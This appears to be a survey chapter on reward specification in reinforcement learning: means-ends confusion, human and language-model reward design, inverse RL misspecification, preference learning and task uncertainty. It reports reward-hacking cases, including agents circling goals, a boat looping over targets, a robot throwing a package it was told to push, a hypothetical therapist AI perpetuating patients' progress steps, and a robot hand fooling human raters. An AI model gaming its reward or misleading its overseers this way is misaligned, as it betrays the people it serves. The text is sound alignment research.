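*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how much damage a slight confusion of means and ends can do. Its example has three states and two actions, "move" and "stay". The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. Each time it tries to move from there, it has a small probability $\epsilon$ of reaching an instrumental goal, which is a means to the real one and has a reward of −1. It can then stay indefinitely or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward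 $M$ and sends it back to the common state. The supervisor wants the highest average reward per step, so the agent should always move.

Suppose $M$ is 100 and $\epsilon$ is 0.01. An agent that always moves averages about 0.97 reward per step. The instrumental goal is then almost as valuable as the terminal goal because it is only one step away. The last column of the table shows a proxy reward made of 95 percent true reward and 5 percent value.

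| State | True reward | Value compared with the common state | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 | 3.9 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 | 99.95 |

The proxy reward is still by far the highest at the terminal goal. But an agent that always moves spends so long in the common state that it earns only about 1.02 per step under the proxy, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal earns 3.9. An agent that maximizes the proxy therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. With these numbers, a little over 2 percent value in the proxy is enough to cause this. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed percentage, however small, the agent gets stuck if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

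They identify two conditions that make an environment this sensitive. First, some states have a high reward, but the agent cannot visit them often. Second, some states have a high value and the agent can visit them often, but their reward is well below average. If the agent could always leave the common state at the first attempt, the first condition would fail and the same 5 percent would do no harm, because staying at the instrumental goal would earn 0.7 per step under the proxy, while always moving would earn about 33. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and no general version exists yet.

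The example also shows why the safe form of shaping rewards changes in potential. If the designer used the values in the table as potentials, the agent would receive about 97 for reaching the instrumental goal but nothing more for staying there.

Several real agents have got stuck this way. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent riding a simulated bicycle that was rewarded for moving closer to a goal but not for reaching it. The agent learned to circle the goal at varying distances, because nothing penalised it for moving away. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course drove in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly without finishing. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people who compulsively wash their hands. A short period without washing is a step towards a cure. Since cured patients leave, a therapist rewarded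 for each such period could keep producing them and never cure anyone.

### How people design rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observed how people with expertise in reinforcement learning write rewards. Their study gives a baseline from before language models commonly did this work. The 30 participants came from four US research universities. Most were PhD students, and seven were advanced undergraduates. Each had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and a reward for a simple grid world, with a bonus of \$10 for the ten best results.

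In this world, food is in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty with a probability of 10 percent per step. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. One correct reward function gives 1 whenever the agent isn't hungry and 0 otherwise. Although all the available algorithms could learn from this reward function, 97 percent of participants added hints to theirs.

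Booth and colleagues computed the best behaviour under each reward and found that 53 percent of participants had written a reward that didn't express the task. With the food and water in neighbouring corners, 83 percent of the rewards worked, but only 47 percent did with them in opposite corners. Testing only the easier layout would therefore have missed that more than a third of all the rewards failed in the harder one.

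The most common cause was a misunderstanding of what a reward does. In 83 percent of the sessions, participants judged how good each situation was and gave it a matching number. Only 30 percent considered how rewards add up over time. One participant gave a reward of 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, which they considered best, and 0.3 to being hungry but not thirsty. The best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever. Drinking is only a means to eating, so this is the same error as in the three-state example.

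Trial and error also led participants to fit their rewards to one training set-up. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout, 15 (68 percent) had dropped an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, Booth and colleagues changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked the rewards by how well agents learned under each value. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07. A good training result is therefore weak evidence that a reward would work with another set-up.

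The study covers one toy task, and a professional with several weeks would probably do better than a student with an hour. But professional tasks have far more than four numbers to set, and people find weights difficult to set even when somebody else has chosen the right features. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners with advanced degrees to set the eight weights of a reward for landing a spacecraft in a simulator. All of them saw pairs of video clips, an expert's preferences between the clips, and the return their weights gave each clip. Six also saw a single score for how well their weights agreed with the expert.

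Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63 percent of the time when participants had the score and 20 percent of the time when they didn't. The 20 percent figure has a standard error of 20 percentage points, which with five participants is possible only if one reward worked almost every time and the other four almost never. Participants changed their weights 44 times on average with the score and 50 times without it, so the score improved the results much more than it reduced the number of changes. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), an earlier study of 11 people, found that the same kind of score also helps people choose between finished rewards.

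### Language models as reward writers

*The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) argues that language models can take over writing rewards, working from people's descriptions in ordinary language of the behaviour they want. It calls a sentence about robots working together without collisions "more expressive than any scalar function". The sentence may well express more, but the agent still maximises a function, so the language model has to choose the features, weights and hints that a programmer would otherwise choose. It can use its general knowledge to fill in what the sentence leaves out.

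Two early systems, Eureka and Text2Reward, established the approach. Eureka, from 2023, has a language model write several reward functions, trains an agent on each, and gives the model numerical results so it can improve the best function. Text2Reward generates reward code from a task description and a compact representation of the environment. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) reports that Eureka and a successor matched or beat expert-written rewards on standard robot tasks.

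The claim that a language model can write rewards may mean that its reward code runs, that an agent trained with it scores well, or that the person who wrote the instruction accepts the agent's behaviour. The studies from 2026 show large gaps between these three outcomes.

### Code that runs

In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to write rewards for simulated rescue, household and cooking tasks. In the rescue task, one instruction was to deliver all supplies of one type before starting on another. As with the task of using each corridor once a day, an ordinary reward couldn't express this, because the state didn't record the last delivery. GPT-4o often wrote code that referred to a variable that didn't exist, so the code failed.

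Qian and colleagues then asked for two rewards instead of one. The first rewards the choice of the next subtask and can depend on the previous subtask. The second rewards how the agent carries out a subtask. This substantially reduced the error rate in all three domains. Errors of this kind do little harm, because a program can detect them before training. The researchers generated eight candidates at a time, and at least one in each batch passed the checks.

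*When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found similar errors in rewards that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for small grid puzzles. Some of the code confused the numbers that stand for different actions, or used information that the environment didn't supply. After the researchers gave the models a complete description of the environment's interface, all the rewards passed automatic checks for such errors, so the errors in these puzzles came mostly from incomplete descriptions.

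Valid code can still implement an instruction incorrectly. In the household task, the robot had to avoid a stool on its way to pick up or put down an egg. When GPT-4o wrote a single reward, that reward penalised being near the stool only at the moment the robot picked up or put down the egg, so the robot didn't avoid the stool on the way.

### Policies that score well

Wang and colleagues used grid puzzles that reward the agent only for solving the whole puzzle, for example by finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. The language model added hints, which didn't have to take the safe form. In one case it gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles to collect this bonus and solved the puzzle only about 5 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding.

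To correct such errors, they trained an agent for 500 practice games and checked the results for warning signs, such as a high reward with few successes. The language model then used the results and any warnings to rewrite its code, up to three times. For five of the nine puzzles, the table shows how often agents succeeded after full training, averaged over ten runs.

| Puzzle | No hints | Model's first attempt | After feedback | Hints written by people |
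|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key and door, large grid | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| Unlock and pick up a box | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| Gap in the lava | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| Four rooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

In the last two puzzles, agents did best without any hints. The gains in the first two are large, but feedback doesn't account for all of them, because the prompts with feedback also listed common mistakes and the first prompt didn't. When the model received only the numerical results and a request to improve the code, agents solved the large key-and-door puzzle 68.6 percent of the time and the corridor puzzle 11.5 percent. Adding the fixed list of common mistakes raised these rates to 87.6 and 70.7 percent. The improvement therefore probably came more from telling the model what usually goes wrong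 than from diagnosing its particular reward.

Feedback had less to correct when stronger models were given a better prompt. When the first prompt also included the list of mistakes and the full description of the interface, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first attempts solved the large key-and-door puzzle 99.5 percent of the time. Feedback raised Claude Opus 5 from 84.2 to 99.9 percent on the corridor puzzle, but Haiku fell from 52.1 to 46.5 percent. None of the six differences, across three models and two puzzles, was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

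Feedback can also damage a good reward. Two of the other tests involved simulated robots that run or hop. These tasks reward speed continuously and have no definition of success, so the program recorded a success rate of zero and warned of reward hacking every time. The language model responded by removing useful parts of its reward. With the same total amount of training, the hopping robot got a return of 882 with the original reward and 525 with the revised one. Wang and colleagues replaced the faulty warning with one based on whether returns were rising or falling. This stopped the false alarms but didn't improve the hopping robot's performance.

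### Behaviour that the author accepts

A robot may achieve a high success rate through behaviour that the instruction rules out. In one task from Lee and colleagues, a humanoid robot has to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target. The benchmark counts a success when the package arrives. With a reward from Eureka, the robot threw the package to the target. Eureka's language model received only numbers, which didn't distinguish throwing from pushing.

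Lee and colleagues' system, Reward Design Agent, uses GPT-5 to split the instruction into subtasks, analyse videos of the trained robot and evaluate each subtask separately. An early version of its reward led the robot to lean its torso against the package and push. The package always arrived, but the behaviour scored only 0.30 out of 1 for following the instruction. GPT-5 detected that the hands were barely touching the package and changed the code so that moving the package forward earned a reward only while both hands touched it. After further rounds, the score rose to 0.68, compared with 0.28 for Eureka.

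On 12 short tabletop tasks, Reward Design Agent scored 0.95 for following the instruction and Eureka scored 0.87. The gap was wider on four longer humanoid tasks, where Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 and Eureka 0.47, although Eureka's success rate was slightly higher. A developer who compared only success rates would have chosen the system that followed instructions less well. On one tabletop task and the package task, adding video analysis to Eureka, with training that continued from the previous round's best agent, raised its average score from 0.35 to 0.82, so most of the improvement came from looking at the behaviour.

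The human-written rewards for the humanoid tasks scored only 0.25, but this comparison is unfair because the people who wrote them had no instructions to follow. The benchmark did not include any, so Lee and colleagues wrote them later. GPT-4.1, rather than a person, judged the behaviour from videos. It is an OpenAI model, like GPT-5, and may share some of GPT-5's blind spots.

Qian and colleagues showed videos from the rescue and cooking tasks to 30 participants, who rated from 1 to 5 how well each agent followed its instruction. For chopping vegetables in the right order, agents trained with the two-part rewards averaged 4.47, and agents trained with ordinary rewards averaged 1.70.

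These ratings also show that a maximum score doesn't guarantee acceptance. Among the cooking agents that had two-part rewards and finished the task, 92.9 percent achieved the maximum score on a handwritten measure of chopping order, but only 71.4 percent received the top rating from every participant. Part of this gap may be noise, since one distracted participant could keep an agent from getting the top rating from everyone. The participants also hadn't written the instruction, so they couldn't know what its author had left unsaid.

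Video feedback works best for errors that are visible and that the instruction mentions. It could show the coffee robot parking on a stain, but not that the coffee is cold. It also doesn't fix every case where rewarding a step toward the goal interferes with reaching it. In a basketball task, Reward Design Agent rewarded the robot for catching the ball, which consistently discouraged it from trying to throw the ball at the basket.

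## Whether a reward can be learned from what people do and choose

A supervisor who can't describe what they want may still be able to show it. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program learns a reward by watching how people do the task. A program can also learn a reward from people's choices between examples of behaviour, which is how developers usually train reward models for language models. Both methods need a model of how people's actions or choices reflect what they want, and errors in that model can cause errors in the learned reward.

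We can't infer what people want from their behaviour without a model of how they choose their actions. Suppose a supervisor always carries their own coffee and never spills it. They may dislike spills and be good at avoiding them, or they may love spills and be bad at causing them. The second explanation is implausible, but it fits the behaviour equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann, cited in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved in 2018 that looking for the simplest combination of reward and behavioural model doesn't solve this problem.

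### Three models of how people act

Most methods rely on one of three models, which Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as follows. Under optimality, the person always takes a best action. Under Boltzmann rationality, they take better actions more often:

$$\Pr(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta Q^*(s,a)},$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Under maximal causal entropy, the person maximises the expected discounted sum of reward plus $\alpha H$, where $H$ measures how evenly they spread their choices and $\alpha$ is a weight. A Boltzmann-rational person values each action as if they will make no mistakes later, whereas this person takes their own future randomness into account.

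Suppose an observer knows everything about the supervisor's reward except the spill penalty $c$, and the short route spills one time in ten. If the supervisor is optimal and always takes the long route, the observer learns only that $c$ is at least 30. A Boltzmann-rational supervisor sometimes makes mistakes, and how often it makes them reveals more about $c$. With $c = 50$ and $\beta = 1$, the short route is worth 3 and the long route 5, so the supervisor takes the long one 88 percent of the time. The observer can work back from 88 percent to a difference of 2, and then to a penalty of 50.

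If the whole reward is unknown, two kinds of ambiguity remain under both noisy models. One is potential shaping, the safe form of hint from the previous section. The other is that reward can be moved between the possible results of an action without changing the average. For example, suppose crossing the door sill causes a spill one time in ten. A supervisor who gives each spill a penalty of 50 would behave exactly like one who doesn't mind spills but gives each crossing a penalty of 5, because both penalties average 5 per crossing.

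Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order if and only if they differ only in these two ways and by a positive factor. So if either noisy model is correct, enough behaviour reveals how the person ranks all policies in that environment. Optimal behaviour reveals less, because two rewards can have the same best policies but rank the others differently.

The ranking may not carry over to another environment. If a lid reduces the chance of a spill to 4 percent, a supervisor who dislikes spills will switch to the short route and one who dislikes the sill will not, even though nothing they did before the lid was added could have distinguished them.

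### How much a wrong model matters

No model of a person is exactly right, so we need to know how quickly the learned reward gets worse as the model does. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, a 2024 paper by the same two researchers, measures this with a STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically and 1 when they rank them in reverse. If the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's, or its transition model has any error, the distance between the learned reward and the person's actual reward can't be guaranteed to be below 0.5, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between them.

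For example, suppose a reward gives 9,900 for entering a server room, −100 for each further step inside and −10,000 for leaving. With a discount factor of 0.99, entering and staying forever is worth $9{,}900 - 9{,}900 = 0$, and leaving at any point also gives a total of zero. A learner that assumes 0.99 can therefore add this reward to any other without changing how well the other reward fits the person's behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.98, entering and staying is worth $9{,}900 - 4{,}900 = 5{,}000$, so an agent with that discount factor might enter the server room and stay there forever.

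With a similar reward, a small error in the transition model can change the average reward noticeably. If each clean crossing of the sill earns 1,000 and each spill earns −9,000, the average is zero when 10 percent of crossings end in a spill, but −100 when 11 percent do.

The paper also proves that, under either noisy model, small errors in the observed behaviour can lead to a distance arbitrarily close to 1. This can happen when people hardly care which option they get. Someone who very slightly prefers the long corridor might take it 50.1 percent of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.9 percent. Confusing the two reverses the learned preference. Because a STARC distance ignores scale, this reversal has the largest possible distance, even though a person who hardly cares would lose little.

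Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, although they find a bad worst case too. When actions are continuous, they can construct, for any data set, a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. This person has a strong habit of taking precisely the recorded actions if they have one particular reward. The habit covers such a narrow range of actions that it hardly affects their behaviour overall. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, and prove a bound that excludes them:

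$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\;\mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big].$$

Here $\tilde\theta$ and $\theta^*$ are the parameters of the learned and the true reward. The right-hand side measures how far the person's behaviour is from the model's predictions, averaged over the states the person visits. The bound on the squared error is proportional to this divergence, so the divergence must fall by a factor of four to halve the bound on the error.

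The constant $\kappa$ comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action has become less attractive as a reward parameter increases, further increases cannot make it more attractive again. For example, if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate never makes them choose vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task where the assumption fails, and warn that anyone who relies on the bound in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

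They also bound the divergence that a wrong discount factor or transition model causes. These bounds shrink to zero as the error does, but they can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 400. By comparison, the divergence between a person who always takes the same action and a model that predicts a random choice among four is only 1.4.

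The results of their experiments look much better than these numbers. In three grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too much about the near future. In a spacecraft-landing game, some simulated pilots misjudged the engines and others were still learning. The reward error grew steadily with the divergence, without jumps. The researchers then recorded ten real players, who tended to crash because they didn't allow for gravity, and trained a policy to imitate them. The learned reward steadily improved as the assumed model moved from near-optimal play towards this policy.

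The two papers don't contradict each other. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward fits the behaviour best, while the large errors in the later paper come from the many rewards that fit equally well. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* objects that this assumption fails in most real cases. It also objects to measuring the distance between rewards directly, because two rewards with tiny values can be very close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

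The experiments avoid most of the ambiguity because the unknown part of the reward was always a single number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. The same is true of the coffee task if only the penalty is unknown. If the short route really spills 11 percent of the time and the observer assumes 10 percent, they will infer a penalty of 55 instead of 50. They will not infer a reward of 1,000 for clean crossings, because they have already ruled it out.

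However, fixing most of the reward in advance means that a wrong $\beta$ can do harm. When the whole reward is unknown, a wrong $\beta$ only rescales it. But if the penalty for a step is fixed at 1 and the supervisor's $\beta$ is 2 instead of the assumed 1, the observer will infer a penalty of 70 for a spill. In an office where the short route spills one time in twenty, a robot that uses this penalty will take the long route when the short one is better.

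Small errors in the model of the person are therefore tolerable when the developer already knows nearly everything about the reward, but in that case the developer could often have written the reward by hand.

### Choices between pieces of behaviour

Choices can reveal things that actions can't, because people can recognise a good outcome that they couldn't have achieved themselves. But a learner still needs to know what people base their choices on. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) compare three models of how people choose the better of two short pieces of behaviour. In each model, both pieces get a score, and people are more likely to choose the one with the higher score.

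The partial return is the sum of the rewards within the piece, and most work on learning from choices has used it. The cumulative advantage, which Knox and colleagues proposed, is the sum of $Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$, the value of each action taken minus the value of the best action available, so a piece in which every action is the best available scores 0. The bootstrapped return is the partial return plus $V(s_T)$, the person's estimate of how much reward will follow from the last state of the piece.

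In the main example, a robot has to reach a treasure quickly, and the person may wrongly believe that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. Suppose the grid is a row of seven cells, with the robot in the second and the treasure in the seventh. Each step gives a reward of -1, and reaching the treasure gives 10. In piece A, the robot takes one step left, and in piece B, it takes two steps right.

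| Score | A, no wrapping | B, no wrapping | A, believed wrapping | B, believed wrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | −1 | −2 |
| Cumulative advantage | −2 | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Bootstrapped return | 3 | 5 | 8 | 5 |

Under the partial return, people should prefer A whatever they believe about the grid, because A is shorter. Under the other two scores, people who know the grid prefer B, and people who believe it wraps around prefer A, because they think A leaves the robot one step from the treasure.

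Now suppose the person has the false belief, and the robot knows the grid but assumes that the person does too. If the robot interprets the choices as cumulative advantages, it concludes that moving left from the first cell is a perfect action. In the real grid, that move hits a wall and leaves the robot where it is, so the robot can explain the person's approval only by supposing that the action itself has a large reward. It therefore learns a reward for walking into the wall, and an agent that optimises this reward will keep walking into it.

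A learner that uses the bootstrapped return fits two functions, a reward $r$ and a value estimate $V$. If people choose by bootstrapped return, the false belief makes the first cell look valuable, and the learner captures this effect in $V$, which the developer can discard. The data can separate the two functions because $r$ applies at every step while $V$ depends only on where a piece ends, so $V$ cancels out when two pieces that end in the same cell are compared.

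Marklund and Van Roy prove that if $r$ and $V$ fit all the choices, then $r$ correctly ranks entire futures. The proof assumes that a reward can express the person's preferences over endless futures, and that the person judges a piece by imagining, correctly or not, how it would continue. It also assumes that the effects of the piece eventually fade in this imagined continuation. The learned reward may differ from the true one by a constant at every step. This does no harm in a task that never ends, but in one that does, like fetching coffee, it could change which route is best.

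In a test with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid, one of whom believed the grid wrapped around, the learner recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons of three-step pieces, or 600 for each cell, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the value estimates were larger, and faster when both pieces in a comparison ended in the same cell.

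The next table shows when each kind of learner recovers the right reward from unlimited data.

| People choose by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | yes | no | yes |
| Cumulative advantage | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct | only if their beliefs are correct |
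| Bootstrapped return | no | no | yes |

Bootstrapped return is the safest assumption for a learner, but it doesn't help if people actually choose by cumulative advantage and have false beliefs. The learner then learns an $r$ that rewards walking into the wall, as the other learners do. Finding out which score people use requires testing real people, not simulated ones.

Most work assumes that people choose between pieces of behavior by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each piece. Under this assumption, a learner treats the later outcomes people expect as rewards within the piece itself. If chess players usually choose the piece of play in which the opponent loses their queen, the learner will reward capturing the queen for its own sake, as a designer who confuses means and ends might.

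### What people believe the agent did

So far, the people choosing could see exactly what had happened, even if they mispredicted what would come next. In a 2017 experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such approval as approval of the behaviour people believed they saw.

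They assume that people judge behaviour by features, such as whether the ball was grasped. If $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$ is how strongly feature $\omega$ is present in a trajectory $\xi$, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly a person believes it is present after observation $o$, and $R_\omega$ is how much they value it, then

$$G(\xi)=\sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega \qquad\text{and}\qquad G_O(o)=\sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega .$$

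$G$ is the true return and $G_O$ is the score the person gives. A human belief model consists of the features, both sets of strengths, and any limits on the possible values. The learner knows the model and the scores, and works out $R$ from them.

Suppose the supervisor watches the coffee robot through a camera, values delivered coffee at 10 and a stain at −50, and ignores the number of steps. They give a clean delivery 10 and a delivery with a visible stain −40. When the robot delivers the coffee and parks on a stain, the camera shows a clean floor and they give the delivery 10. An ordinary learner would treat this score as approval of parking on stains. A learner with the belief model can infer the values 10 and −50 from the first two scores and conclude that the third delivery was worth −40.

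This works only because the supervisor saw a stain at least once. If every stain had been hidden, the scores would not show how much the supervisor dislikes stains. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the scores determine the true return of every possible trajectory. This is guaranteed if the true features of each trajectory are a weighted combination of features that people believed they saw in some observation. So people don't need to understand every situation correctly, as long as they have judged all the relevant features somewhere.

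Nobody can write down an exact list of the features a person uses, so Lang and Forré also define a weaker requirement. One belief model covers another if it can represent every combination of returns and scores that the other can represent. A complete model that covers the true one can be used in its place. For example, suppose the supervisor thinks only of "mess", while the learner's model has separate features for stains on the floor and on the desk. This model covers the supervisor's if "mess" is a weighted sum of the two features, both in reality and in what the supervisor believes. Because of the extra detail, the learner needs observations that distinguish the two kinds of stain.

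One proposal, offered without experiments, is to build covering models from the internal features of large pretrained models, which may be rich enough to contain whatever people care about. The developer would also need to know what people believed they saw, which is hardest to find out when an agent does something that people don't understand.

### Scores and comparisons

Developers can learn from individual scores or from the differences between them. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies data in which each prompt has several responses with numerical rewards, and shows that comparing responses to the same prompt eliminates one kind of error.

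Suppose a chatbot answers easy and hard questions in either a careful or a careless style. The careful style always adds 0.125 to an answer's score, and an easy question always adds 0.75. In the data, a quarter of the answers to easy questions and three quarters of the answers to hard ones are careful, so careful answers average 0.31 and careless ones 0.56. If a learner's reward can depend only on style and it fits the scores directly, it will rate careless answers higher however much data it has. But the careful answer to any given question still scores 0.125 more than the careless one, so a learner that fits the differences between answers to the same question is almost certain to rate careful answers higher after 20 questions.

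Fitting the scores directly can have lower regret than the pairwise method when there is no such difference between questions and informative pairs are rare. But in an experiment with responses from a small language model, the pairwise method was clearly better for all three sources of scores once each prompt had at least 64 scored responses. Those scores came from other reward models, not from people.

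Comparisons also can't remove errors that favour one response over another. The paper proves a lower bound that applies to every learning method, pairwise or not. If none of the rewards the learner considers is exactly right, some task gives it an expected regret of at least

$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}}{48}+\frac{R_{\max}}{48}\sqrt{\frac{C\log_2 K}{N}}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of the best reward the learner considers, $K$ is the number of rewards it considers, $N$ is the number of scored responses, and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. In the tasks used to prove the bound, one of the two possible responses makes up only $1/C$ of the data. More data shrinks the second term but not the first. The first term doubles if that response becomes four times rarer. Errors on rare behaviour also cause error-regret mismatch.

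The bound's form matters more than its size. Under the theorem's conditions, the first term never exceeds 0.4 percent of the largest reward. The proof also uses more kinds of prompt as the data grow, so it doesn't show that any single task would remain impossible to learn however much data there was.

### When to trust a learned reward more than a written one

A learned reward has an advantage over a written one when people can recognise a good result more reliably than they can define it, and can see all of the result. For example, someone inspecting a floor can judge a mess that no sensor measures directly. Written rewards are also unreliable, since more than half of the participants in the study by Booth and colleagues got theirs wrong.

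A written reward is better than a learned one when the intended task is already a rule, or when people can't judge the result. A person comparing two long mathematical proofs may prefer the one that looks more convincing, even if it's wrong, whereas a reward for passing a proof checker doesn't depend on how convincing a proof looks. A written reward also has an advantage when the environment is going to change. If a programmer penalizes spills, the reward remains correct when somebody puts a lid on the cup. A reward learned from behaviour in the old office may penalize crossing the sill instead, even when nothing spills. Developers could remove this ambiguity by choosing comparisons that include both spills and crossings without spills.

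More data of the same kind doesn't correct a wrong model of the people who supplied it. A developer can instead fit the reward several times under different plausible assumptions, for example with discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, or with and without a value estimate for the last state. If agents trained on these rewards behave differently in ways that matter to the supervisor, the data aren't enough to determine the task. Agreement between the agents is weaker evidence, because all the assumptions may share a mistake. It also helps if some of the behaviour is judged by people who know more than the original judges, such as someone who has asked the robot to move and looked underneath it.

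## How an agent can represent doubt about its task and decide when to ask

When several reward functions fit the evidence but would lead to different behaviour, an agent can guess, act cautiously or ask. To choose well, it needs to represent what it doesn't know about its task and estimate how much an answer would help.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about wishes

In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues distinguish specification uncertainty from empirical uncertainty, which is ignorance of facts. Doubt about a transition model can involve both, but they treat doubt about the reward as specification uncertainty alone because they assume that people could state their preferences exactly if they had time to work them out.

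More observation reduces empirical uncertainty. If the coffee robot sees 100 spills in 1,000 trips by the short route, it can be fairly sure that the chance of a spill is between 8 and 12 percent. But it could watch a million trips and learn nothing about $c$, the penalty for a spill. Watching the supervisor's choices may help, but not if the supervisor has never considered how much a clean carpet matters. A question can help even then, because it gives the supervisor a reason to work out an answer.

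Some vague instructions become clear when an agent looks around. In *Actively Resolving Contextual Uncertainty for Underspecified Tasks in Natural Language* (2026), a robot receives an incomplete instruction in an unfamiliar environment and has to infer what would count as success, partly from what its camera shows. If a robot is told to fetch "the mug", it can tell which mug is meant by looking when the kitchen contains only one, but when there are two, looking shows only that the instruction is ambiguous.

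Marklund and colleagues analyse the designer's doubt. They want to evaluate agents, including any probabilities that a designer builds into them. An agent that decides for itself when to ask needs its own representation of doubt.

### Representations and their decision rules

Suppose the short route causes a spill only one time in twenty, and the robot knows that $c$ is either 10 or 90. The short route is then worth 7.5 if $c$ is 10 and 3.5 if $c$ is 90, while the long route is worth 5 in both cases. Four decision rules lead to different choices in this office.

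| Decision rule | Short route | Long route | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest expected value, if 10 and 90 are equally likely | 5.5 | 5 | short |
| Best worst case | 3.5 | 5 | long |
| Smallest possible regret | 1.5 | 2.5 | short |
| Act only where the candidates agree | best if $c$ is 10 | best if $c$ is 90 | wait or ask |

Maximising expected value requires a probability for each candidate reward function. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) showed how to derive these probabilities from prior knowledge and an expert's behaviour. Somebody still has to supply the prior, and maximising expected value ignores risk, so it treats an even gamble between 7.5 and 3.5 as no worse than a certain 5.5.

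*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) lets the designer choose how much that gamble matters. It maximises a weighted average of the expected return and the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen share of the worst cases. If that share is half, the short route's conditional value at risk is 3.5, and the robot takes it only if the expected return has more than 75 percent of the weight. The paper recommends more caution for a car that detects an unknown object on the road than for a vacuum cleaner that detects an unfamiliar pattern on the floor. A linear program finds the best policy efficiently, but the designer still has to justify the weight and the share.

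If nobody can justify any probabilities, the agent can keep a plain set of candidate rewards. The worst-case rule, which the Lavaland robots used, guarantees a value of 5 here but gives up 2.5 if spills hardly matter. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, prefer minimax regret. For each policy, they find the candidate reward under which it loses most compared with the best policy for that reward. They then choose the policy whose largest loss is smallest:

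$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal R}\;\Big(\max_{\pi'}V_r^{\pi'}-V_r^{\pi}\Big).$$

Here $\mathcal R$ is the set of candidates and $V_r^{\pi}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $r$. In the example, choosing the route at random does even better. A robot that takes the short route with probability 5/8 has an expected regret of at most 0.94.

This rule limits the loss without probabilities, but computing the exact solution is feasible only for small MDPs. The rule also gives unlikely candidates as much influence as likely ones. If somebody adds a penalty of 1,000 to the set, the robot takes the short route only about 5 percent of the time.

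Developers of language models often train a group, or ensemble, of reward models that differ in their random starting points, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of doubt. The policy can then maximise the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. Averaging reduces only the errors that the models make independently. If each model has a typical independent error of 2 points and they all share an error of 1 point, averaging 16 models reduces the independent error to 0.5 points and leaves the shared error at 1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that a growing ensemble with a shared bias converges to the policy that suits the biased average.

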